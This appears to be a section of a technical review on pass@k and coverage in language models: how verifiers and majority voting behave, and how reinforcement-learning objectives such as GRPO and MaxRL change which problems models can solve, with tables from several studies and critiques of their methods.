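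Extra samples are directly useful when a good checker exists before anyone knows the answer. Proof checkers are the clearest case. Unit tests come close, but Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They also examined 122 CodeContests problems and found that 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Reference answers can be wrong too. Llama-3-70B never matched the incorrect answer key for one GSM8K problem in 10,000 attempts, while the smaller Llama-3-8B sometimes did and got credit for a wrong answer.

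A verifier that accepts some wrong answers causes the most errors on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct 92% of the time if p = 0.1, but only 9% of the time if p = 0.001. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these odds, because the expected ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted stays the same.

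Computation per attempt also matters, since k counts only attempts. When Brown and colleagues gave both models equal computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on MATH, GSM8K and a set of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

Without a verifier, the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. This works only if the right answer is more common than each wrong answer. With many samples, voting would score 100% on model D's prompts if the wrong answers were scattered, because the right answer's 30% would be the largest share. It would score 0% if each prompt had a wrong answer that came up 40% of the time. Pass@k would approach 100% in both cases. Model C would score 50% by either method.

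Brown and colleagues measured the difference on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best of their methods without a checker, which used voting, a learned reward model or both, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. When correct answers are rare among the samples, they still raise coverage, but voting doesn't select them.

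Longer reasoning may make voting less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measures how well agreement among samples separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, agreement scored 0.927 for a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning mode off and 0.876 with it on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.902 and 0.838.

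## Pass@k of language models before and after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. They compared pass@k curves before and after training, mostly for public models that other groups had trained with GRPO or a close relative:

| Task | Starting model | Trained version | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
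| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B; DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Visual maths | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | their own run on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, or about twice that for DeepCoder and its starting model.

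The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at a k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind as k increased. The pattern was the same on code and visual maths tasks.

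After reinforcement learning, the models failed to solve some problems they had solved before, and they solved almost no new ones. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 23 before training. After training, it solved 19 of those and 1 new problem.

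Yue and colleagues infer that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can reach. As further support, they measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, and found that the answers resembled text the base model tends to write. Two problems are little evidence, and a model with a very different success rate can still write text that looks typical of the base model. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

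### Coverage during one training run

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH dataset, with 8 rollouts per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the base model. They held out 821 problems for testing. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 for GRPO.

| Training step | Training problems | Test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
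| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

At step 150, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had barely changed on those problems and had risen slightly on MATH500. Five other algorithms gave similar results in a companion comparison, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems and at or above the base model's on MATH500. Most of the decline in pass@256 came later, when further training added little to pass@1 on new problems.

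Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@128, but that run stopped at 220 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is odd if drift is what reduces coverage.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, offer a theoretical reason for such a limit. If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, training never samples that answer and so can never reinforce it. Real language models give every text some positive probability, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so they add a version for answers that are merely very improbable. After an update, the probability of any such answer is at most

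γ + (1 − γ) e^β (τ + √(2δ)),

where γ is the weight on deliberate exploration, β is how strongly the update favours reward, τ is the cut-off for "very improbable", and δ limits the KL divergence from the base model, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

This bound is too loose to explain the measurements. Once δ reaches 0.5, the square root reaches 1 and the bound allows any probability. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 50% already requires a divergence of about 0.51. The theorem therefore restricts only updates smaller than the ones these training runs make.

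Their measurements are more useful. They sampled each model up to 8,192 times per problem on maths and 2,048 times on other tasks, including code, science and factual questions. They then counted the problems that each trained model had gained or lost the ability to solve, relative to the model it started from.

| Trained model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, maths | 1,355 | 56 | 5 | 131 |
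| ProRL-1.5B, other tasks | 1,045 | 107 | 31 | 674 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B, all tasks | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, all tasks | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |

Two identical models would also show gains and losses, because a model can solve a problem with a tiny pass rate in one sample and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses exceed gains by a factor of two or more. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every overall comparison they report, for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the models still solved most of the problems they had solved before, and the gains show that the base model does not set a strict upper bound on what the trained model can solve.

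The AIME results at this budget provide little evidence about reasoning, because random guessing would solve almost every problem in 8,192 attempts. Minerva's more free-form answers are harder to guess, and ProRL lost 22 problems on that benchmark and gained none. On one version of LiveCodeBench, it lost 21 and gained 10.

They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. By step 30, the model had lost 22 problems that it could solve before training and gained 13 that it couldn't. By the end, it had lost 61 and gained 5. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved more problems at some intermediate checkpoints than it had before training, but fewer by the end.

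In another comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. With one attempt per problem on MATH500, DAPO scored 85.0% and fine-tuning 78.2%. But fine-tuning led from k = 16 onward, and at k = 256 it reached 99.0%, against 95.2% for DAPO and 96.4% for the base model. The worked solutions used for fine-tuning contain information that the model did not have to discover itself, so the two methods differ in much more than their objective.

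### Why other studies find gains

In October 2026, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found GRPO still ahead of its base model at k = 32. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and tested it on 1,506 maths problems, using one training seed for these figures:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
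| Base model | 19.2% | 38.6% | 47.4% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| GRPO's lead (points) | 23.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

From k = 4 onward, each doubling of k cut the lead by about 3.6 points. If that continued, the curves would cross a little above k = 100, within the range that Yue and colleagues report. The two studies' results may therefore differ only because they stopped sampling at different values of k. Training also differed, since Zhang and Zhang used each of 73,290 prompts about 3.5 times on average, whereas Yue and colleagues' run went through its 2,000 problems nearly 29 times in 450 steps.

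AceReason's results may also depend on the number of attempts. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, most clearly on LiveCodeBench v6. Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on the same benchmark at k = 2,048 and found a pass@k of 64.1% before training and 63.4% after, a difference of one problem.

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual, attributed earlier negative results to short runs in narrow domains. It reported large gains at high k on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on which the base model was weak. It also reported losses on other tasks. Wu and colleagues' re-test supports both findings. The trained model gained on some of the puzzles, including graph colouring, but on standard maths it lost more than it gained.

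Longer training alone therefore does not remove the losses, and the results depend heavily on the task. Differences in answer format make the puzzle results harder to interpret. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and generally wrote answers in the format the checker expected, while its base model often misplaced spaces or wrote fractions in another notation. Wu and colleagues corrected for many such mismatches and still found gains. They suggest that training may make the model more reliable at combining steps it could already do separately, or at finishing in an acceptable format, but did not test either idea.

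Wen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning because they count only correct answers reached by sound reasoning. By that measure, DAPO-32B scored higher than its base model on AIME at every k. The margin was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions in few attempts. They saw no improvement on Minerva, which they attribute to training only on maths problems with whole-number answers, since Minerva includes many physics problems.

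Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The pass rate is then 26%, and GRPO's average advantage is about 1.46 for rollouts with sound reasoning and −0.36 for the rest. However, a rollout with flawed reasoning and a right answer still gets a positive advantage. When they reproduced DAPO, the pass rate on easy training questions approached 100%, but a substantial share of the reasoning remained faulty.

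This argument concerns how often the model reasons well, so it doesn't show how many problems the model can solve at large k. The argument would also hold under expected reward, since subtracting the mean reward is enough to give sound reasoning a positive average advantage.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

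That small average for ordinary GRPO combines large changes in both directions. Averaged over the benchmarks, pass@256 rose by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so GRPO evidently does not always reduce coverage. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

Some of the starting scores look too low to reflect the models' ability. Cai and colleagues report 16.7% at k = 256 on AIME 2024 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Answers that hit the length limit or missed the required format could explain the difference. If so, some of the training gain might come from learning to avoid these failures. The teacher's solutions also supply outside information, so the curriculum's results don't come from reinforcement learning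 alone.

All these comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters and tasks that require a single answer or program, so they provide little evidence about much larger models or agents that act over many steps.

### Rival explanations of a fall in coverage

Hard prompts contribute little to the gradient of expected reward, so training should bring fast gains on easy prompts and almost none on hard ones. This explains why coverage doesn't rise, but not why it would fall, because a prompt that receives no useful update should keep its old pass rate unless noise or training on other prompts lowers it.

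The likelihood objective gives hard prompts more weight, but only if sampling finds a correct answer. A model with a 0.5% pass rate on a prompt has a 72% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, but a group of 8 contains a correct answer only about 4% of the time. Over 29 passes through the data, roughly one group would contain a correct answer. MaxRL would give that lone success eight times the advantage it would get from subtracting the mean alone, but the model would still have just one success to learn from. Pass@256 depends heavily on prompts like this, so larger groups or adaptive sampling may matter as much as the weighting.

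**Ray interference** predicts a fall in pass@k, because in Schaul and colleagues' two-prompt problem, progress on the easy prompt hurts performance on the hard one. It also predicts a recovery, because the interference weakens once the model has nearly solved the easy prompt. No recovery appears in Yue and colleagues' 450 training steps or Wu and colleagues' 300. This doesn't rule out ray interference, because pass@1 on Yue and colleagues' training problems was only 42.5% at the end and many easier problems still had room to improve.

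Likelihood should reduce this kind of interference by giving hard prompts more influence early on, although easy ones may then suffer instead.

If a model trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset is learning those particular problems, the gap between its results on them and on new problems should widen. It did in Yue and colleagues' run, where pass@1 rose after step 150 by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems. Over the full run, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on the training problems and 5.2 on the test problems.

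Overfitting probably contributed, but it can't fully explain the drop in coverage, which also occurred on the training problems. The likelihood objective wouldn't obviously fix overfitting, since it would put more weight on whichever training problems remained unsolved, including any that the model could answer only by luck or by memorising. Training on more problems or stopping earlier would address overfitting more directly.

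**Entropy loss.** Training usually makes the model's choices less random, which could stop it from trying unusual approaches. If so, adding randomness back should restore coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the trained model until its entropy, a measure of randomness, matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Wu and colleagues found that randomness at each token rose after reinforcement learning for ProRL and DAPO-32B, while the variety of their final answers fell. The fall in variety is hard to interpret, since a model that answers every question correctly must give the same final answer each time it sees a question. They also claim, as part of their theory, that reinforcement learning can only lower entropy, but this isn't true in general. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the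 time, raising the right one to 50% makes its output more random.

Pass@k does not measure variety among a prompt's correct solutions. Losing that variety therefore lowers coverage only if the model also favors the remaining approaches on other problems that need a different one.

The likelihood objective doesn't prevent that loss of variety. Consider again the three paths to 17 × 24, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, and treat all the failures as a single wrong path. Suppose each path has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Under expected reward, the log-ratio between the first two paths changes at the rate

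(m₁ − m₂)(1 − p),

where m₁ and m₂ are their current probabilities. The more common path therefore keeps pulling ahead. Likelihood divides this rate by p, but it divides every other rate by p as well, so the model passes through the same states at a different speed. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the first path's share of correct answers has grown from 50% to about 91% under both objectives.

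**Many equally good solutions.** Dymetman argued in May 2026 that infinitely many policies maximise a right-or-wrong reward, and that the reward does not favour diverse ones. In the example, a model that always uses the first path and a model that spreads its answers over all three both reach p = 1. If so, the variety of a trained model's answers should depend on the starting model, the optimiser and the noise in training.

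Likelihood has the same problem, because log p is also highest whenever p = 1, whatever the mix of correct paths. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model selects one solution. Wu and colleagues show that as the penalty becomes very weak, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its correct answers unchanged. The three paths would keep their shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. This result describes the optimum, which a real run may never reach, and it doesn't explain why the small penalty in Yue and colleagues' test lowered pass@128.

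### What the curves show about the objective

Comparing a model before and after training measures the effect of the whole procedure, including its data, length, group size, optimiser and objective. Wu and colleagues say this about their own results and call for "matched interventions" to find the causes. Lower coverage after GRPO would be consistent with any of the five explanations, and switching to likelihood would directly address only the first two. GRPO also differs from expected reward, so a crossing between its pass@k curve and the base model's is not strictly a result about expected reward.

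Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, whose objectives differ slightly. On their test problems, RLOO's pass@1 was 28.1%, against 25.1% for GRPO. Its pass@256 was 69.2% against 68.3%, a difference of about seven problems. With groups of 8 responses, the two methods weight hard and medium prompts so similarly that this comparison is unlikely to reveal a benefit from favouring hard ones.

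Zhang and Zhang provide a more informative comparison, between their own method, GGPO, and an earlier one called AGRO. Both methods compare rewards within a group after adjusting for drift from a reference model, and reset that reference every 160 updates. When the adjustment is negligible, AGRO gives the K correct answers in a group of N a total advantage proportional to K(N − K), as in RLOO, while GGPO gives them a total advantage proportional to N − K, as in MaxRL. GGPO's pass@k was 1.5 points higher than AGRO's at k = 1 and 4.7 points higher at k = 32, where GGPO reached 73.9%.

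One would expect this if likelihood-style weighting helped the model keep or gain rare successes. But GGPO also gives extra weight to correct answers whose probability has grown least since the last reset, which could preserve variety by itself. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change only the weight on each prompt.

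## Experiments that compare the objectives directly

To isolate the effect of an objective, researchers have to train copies of one starting model on the same prompts with the same number of rollouts, changing only the advantages. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) reports such comparisons in four settings.

| Task | Model | Training data | Rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
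| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet-50, random start | 20 passes through a fixed set | varied |
| Solving mazes | 3-million-parameter transformer | 1 million generated mazes | 4 to 128 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 50 passes through a fixed set | 128 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base | about 5 passes through 50,000 problems | 16 |

### Photographs, where the exact likelihood is available

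For an image classifier, the log-likelihood objective is cross-entropy, so an experiment on ImageNet can compare the sampling methods with the exact objective that MaxRL approximates. Each rollout was a label drawn from the model's probabilities. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so an untrained network starts with a pass rate of about 0.1%.

REINFORCE with a baseline barely improved, with pass rates still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. GRPO improved with more rollouts but stayed behind. MaxRL came closer to cross-entropy as the number of rollouts grew and roughly matched it from about 1,024 per image. This is consistent with the truncation formula, which implies that at p = 0.001 MaxRL keeps 64% of the likelihood gradient with 1,024 rollouts and only 1.5% with 16. Weighting by 1/√p beat GRPO and REINFORCE, but MaxRL overtook it at pass@128 with 128 times fewer rollouts.

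The researchers also measured the length of the gradient on 1,000 images, using 131,072 rollouts per image to remove most of the sampling noise. Cross-entropy and MaxRL had their longest gradients on images with pass rates near zero, while GRPO had its longest near 50%. These results match the formulas for each method's update size.

REINFORCE's stall is weaker evidence than it looks. In an untrained network, nearly every photograph has a pass rate p close to 0.1%, so dividing by p multiplies all the gradients by about 1,000. The optimiser was plain gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't rescale small gradients, so a learning rate 1,000 times higher would have given REINFORCE nearly the same expected first step as cross-entropy. The researchers tried eight learning rates, but the highest was 1.0, only ten times the one they chose. The experiment shows that expected reward is extremely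 slow at ordinary learning rates, but it can't show how much of that comes from giving hard images less weight than easy ones, since there are hardly any easy ones at the start.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that training from scratch may explain the failure. In a separate check on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, REINFORCE produced usable gradients, though they were small on hard prompts. MaxRL's gradients were largest on prompts with pass rates near zero.

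### Mazes without repeated data

In the maze experiments, a tiny transformer first learned to write routes through 17 × 17 grids in a short supervised phase, so every method began with some successes. In the first set of runs, each method trained for 9,000 steps on 256 mazes per step. RLOO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse at every k than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

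The prompt weights don't easily explain the first of those results. With 4 rollouts, MaxRL follows the objective of order 3, whose weight runs from 1 on a maze the model always solves to 3 on one it never solves. It is surprising that a threefold difference in weight helped more than 32 times as much sampling. Perhaps the model was close to a point where slightly more emphasis on hard mazes let it improve past a plateau. Something other than the prompt weight, such as the size of the updates, may also have contributed.

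A second set of runs compared more methods, with 32 mazes per step, 128 rollouts per maze and 20,000 steps:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for randomness | 47.2 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Differential Smoothing | 50.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 |
| SELF | 46.1 | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| Pass@16 training | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

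(Differential Smoothing encourages randomness in successful answers and discourages it in failed ones. SELF redirects training towards problems with low success rates. The pass@16 runs used Walder and Karkhanis's method.)

These runs drew 640,000 mazes from a supply of a million, so no method had to train on the same maze twice, and overfitting to repeated mazes can't explain the gaps. GRPO's nearly flat curve means that the mazes fell into two groups. GRPO succeeded about 92% of the time, on average, on the mazes it could solve within 256 attempts, and it almost never solved the other 57%. A maze in the second group gives no gradient, so GRPO had little left to learn from.

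The researchers also tried graded rewards, giving shorter routes a higher score, and maximised the logarithm of the mean reward. With 16 rollouts per maze and a somewhat larger transformer, this objective beat GRPO on both the average and the best of 32 attempts. GRPO's best-of-32 score had collapsed by the end of training.

### Fifty passes through GSM8K

The GSM8K runs tested the opposite case, in which the model trains repeatedly on a small fixed dataset. The test problems came from GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the original test set.

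| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 27.5 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with a bonus for randomness | 31.1 | 42.4 | 51.6 |
| Differential Smoothing | 31.4 | 42.7 | 52.3 |
| Pass@16 training | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat RLOO, which maximizes expected reward, by 5.7 points with one attempt and by 34.9 points with 1,024 attempts. Adding bonuses for randomness recovered very little of the lost coverage, which is evidence against a general loss of randomness as the cause.

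The researchers suggest that GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved prompts may contribute to the loss of coverage when a dataset contains many easy prompts. But the table shows that RLOO, which has no such extra weight, ended with almost the same coverage as GRPO, so the extra weight can't have been the main cause here.

The ranking depends heavily on the length of the run. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, when MaxRL was still behind them. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving. A developer limited to 10 passes, whose users got one attempt each, would have chosen GRPO. A comparison at 50 passes also measures GRPO and RLOO long after their best point, when their coverage had fallen far below the starting model's. MaxRL's coverage stayed above the starting model's for much of the run. Its best pass@1 was also the highest of the three, so its advantage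 doesn't depend entirely on when training stopped.

Every ten passes, the researchers plotted how pass rates were distributed over the training problems. Under GRPO and RLOO, fewer and fewer problems had intermediate pass rates, until most were at 0 or 1. Under MaxRL, pass rates stayed spread out and gradually rose. GRPO and RLOO were therefore running out of problems that could still provide a gradient, while MaxRL was not. MaxRL also found at least one correct rollout on a larger share of the training prompts throughout training, both here and in the maze and Qwen3 runs.

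This is the paper's best evidence for the mechanism its theory proposes, but it comes from a 360-million-parameter model on easy problems.

### Why pass@16 training loses at pass@16

MaxRL beat pass@16 training at pass@16 itself, by 15.5 points on the mazes and 6.7 on GSM8K. It also beat RLOO at pass@1, which is what RLOO maximises. If pass@16 training and RLOO had each found the best possible model for their own objective, MaxRL could not have beaten either of them at that objective on new problems of the same kind. An explanation of these results therefore has to include how training proceeds and how well it generalises, as well as the objective.

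The GSM8K results could have ordinary explanations. The model was trained on one set of problems and tested on another, so a method could do better than its rival on the training problems but worse on the test. The test also measured a slightly different quantity from the one being trained, because training sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while testing used 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, which makes answers less varied.

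Overfitting can't explain the maze results. One possible explanation is that pass@16 training shrinks its updates too early as the pass rate rises. Its update is largest at a pass rate of about 6% and falls below 5% of that maximum by a pass rate of 30%. MaxRL with 128 rollouts has its largest update at a similar pass rate, about 4%, but at 30% its update is still nearly three-quarters of the maximum. If practice on mazes the model solves about half the time teaches skills that help with unsolved ones, pass@16 training gets little of that benefit.

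After pass@16 training, the pass@k curve is almost flat, rising from 74.5% to 77.9%, so the model solves most mazes nearly every time and the rest almost never. The account above instead predicts a steep curve, with many mazes solved only some of the time. Shared parameters evidently raised the success rate on those mazes to nearly 100%. The researchers suggest that combining the signals from many values of k makes better use of the data, but they leave open why the model almost never solves the last 22%.

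The result fits the view that maximizing likelihood is a better way to train rather than a better definition of success. It also means that the prompt weight alone poorly predicts which method will score higher, even on the metric the weight was designed for.

### Competition maths with Qwen3

The largest MaxRL runs trained two Qwen3 base models for 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The main tests were AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. In seven of the eight model-benchmark comparisons, MaxRL's coverage was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. On the 4-billion-parameter model, MaxRL had higher pass@1 than GRPO throughout training, while on the smaller model it started lower and then caught up, as on GSM8K.

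MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage, depending on the model and the benchmark. On four other benchmarks, it needed up to 20.5 times fewer. These figures assume a perfect verifier to pick out the right answer.

A ratio of sample counts can make a moderate difference in coverage look very large. If every doubling of the samples adds 2 points of coverage, an 8.5-point lead is equivalent to a 19-fold saving in samples. MaxRL's answers were longer than GRPO's during training. If they are also longer at test time, the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in samples.

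Majority voting, which needs no verifier, gives a more modest picture for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| MATH-500 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Minerva | 18.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

The votes used 4,096 samples per problem on the first three benchmarks and 2,048 on the others. MaxRL is ahead on every benchmark, but its only large gain is on BeyondAIME. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so MaxRL's lead there is a single problem. A user without a verifier would therefore get far less from MaxRL than the coverage figures suggest.

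The researchers also tested whether training with MaxRL let the model solve problems it could not solve before. With 4,096 samples per problem on AIME 2025, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27. The GRPO model solved one problem that the base model did not and missed one that the base model solved. The MaxRL model solved every problem that either of the others solved, plus three that neither did.

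Those three problems are weak evidence of new ability. Of the 12,288 samples on them, 15 were correct, and uniform random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would produce about 12 on average. The researchers also report that the base and GRPO models assigned very low probability to the text of those 15 solutions, much lower than to a set of wrong answers written by the base model. But a model nearly always assigns higher probability to its own writing than to another model's. A better control would have been MaxRL's solutions to problems that all three models could solve. These numbers don't show whether the 15 solutions contain sound reasoning, but reading the solutions would settle it.

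For the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tested other prompt weights. MaxRL matched or beat a weight of 1/√p, with savings of up to 12.4 times. It also beat a weight of p(1 − p), which favours prompts of medium difficulty, with savings of 12.6 to 29.0 times. It matched or beat pass@k training at k = 4, 8 and 16, with the clearest gaps on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME. This setting did not include RLOO, so the largest models provide no direct comparison between likelihood and expected reward. GRPO is a fair substitute on hard prompts, because with 16 rollouts it weights them only about twice as heavily as medium ones.

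### A larger test at Meta

Decugis and colleagues at Meta ran an independent comparison with bigger models and other tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as an agent that fixes software bugs over up to 128 turns. They tested MaxRL only in the bug-fixing runs, but the programming runs still test more broadly whether extra weight on hard prompts helps.

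These are results on LiveCodeBench v6, in per cent:

| Method | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@100 | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Dr. GRPO (expected reward) | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Pass@8 training | 33.8 | 61.1 | not run | not run |
| Weight 1 − p | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE (adaptive) | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

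Expected reward raised pass@100 by 10 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and almost 15 on the larger one, so it doesn't always reduce coverage when it improves accuracy. Weighting prompts by 1 − p, which mildly emphasizes hard ones, improved the smaller model's pass@k at every k and made no clear difference to the larger model. There was also a counterpart to the pass@16 puzzle, in that pass@8 training ended with slightly lower coverage than expected reward, and the weight 1 − p beat expected reward at pass@1.

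Decugis and colleagues evaluated each method once its results had levelled off, which was at 20,000 steps for Dr. GRPO, 30,000 for pass@8 training and FADE, and 50,000 for the weight 1 − p on the 7-billion-parameter model. This is a reasonable way to compare final quality, but it doesn't show how much training each method needed. They also chose checkpoints based on evaluation results, which tends to make every method look slightly better than it is.

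On AIME, which was not part of the training, the results for the 32-billion-parameter model vary widely. Training with the weight 1 − p gave a pass@1 of 41.2% on AIME 2024 and 27.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 58.4% and 46.1% for Dr. GRPO. A variant of the 1 − p method that scales right and wrong answers differently reached 70.3% and 58.7%. Gaps this large between such similar methods are probably due more to chance in individual runs, or to some change in the length or format of answers, than to the weighting of prompts.

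To find how strongly to emphasize hard prompts, Decugis and colleagues computed each method's focus, the pass rate at which its total push towards correct answers is largest. The focus is 50% for expected reward and 33% for the weight 1 − p. On LiveCodeBench, methods with a focus between 25% and 40% reached the highest pass@100. Their explanation is that the signal from very hard prompts comes from few successes, so emphasizing those prompts more makes each update noisier.

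The pass rate at which MaxRL's update is largest depends on the group size N. At pass rate p, the update is proportional to (1 − p) − (1 − p)^N, which peaks at a pass rate of 26% with 8 rollouts, 17% with 16 and 4% with 128. In the small groups that large models usually train with, the peak is therefore at the edge of the range that Meta found best. In very large groups it approaches zero, so Meta's finding is evidence against using much larger groups to get closer to the exact likelihood, at least on programming problems. In the maze experiments, however, MaxRL did best with its largest groups.

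The bug-fixing runs used groups of 8. Decugis and colleagues fitted a power law to each model's pass@k curve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The exponent was 0.39 for the starting model, 0.34 after Dr. GRPO, 0.37 after MaxRL and 0.39 with the weight 1 − p. Doubling the number of attempts removes roughly 24% of the remaining failures at an exponent of 0.39 and 21% at 0.34. Extra attempts therefore helped nearly as much after training with either weight that favours hard prompts as they did before training, but helped less after Dr. GRPO. The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, and MaxRL did no better than the simpler weight.

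They also compared each prompt's log-odds of success before and after a stretch of training. If all prompts gain equally, a line fitted to the later values against the earlier ones has a slope of 1. A steeper line means that easy prompts gained more. The slope was 1.23 for Dr. GRPO, close to the 1.19 predicted from the weight formula, and about 1 or slightly less for MaxRL and the weight 1 − p. However, Dr. GRPO also had the largest average gain, so on this task favouring hard prompts made progress more even but somewhat slower overall.

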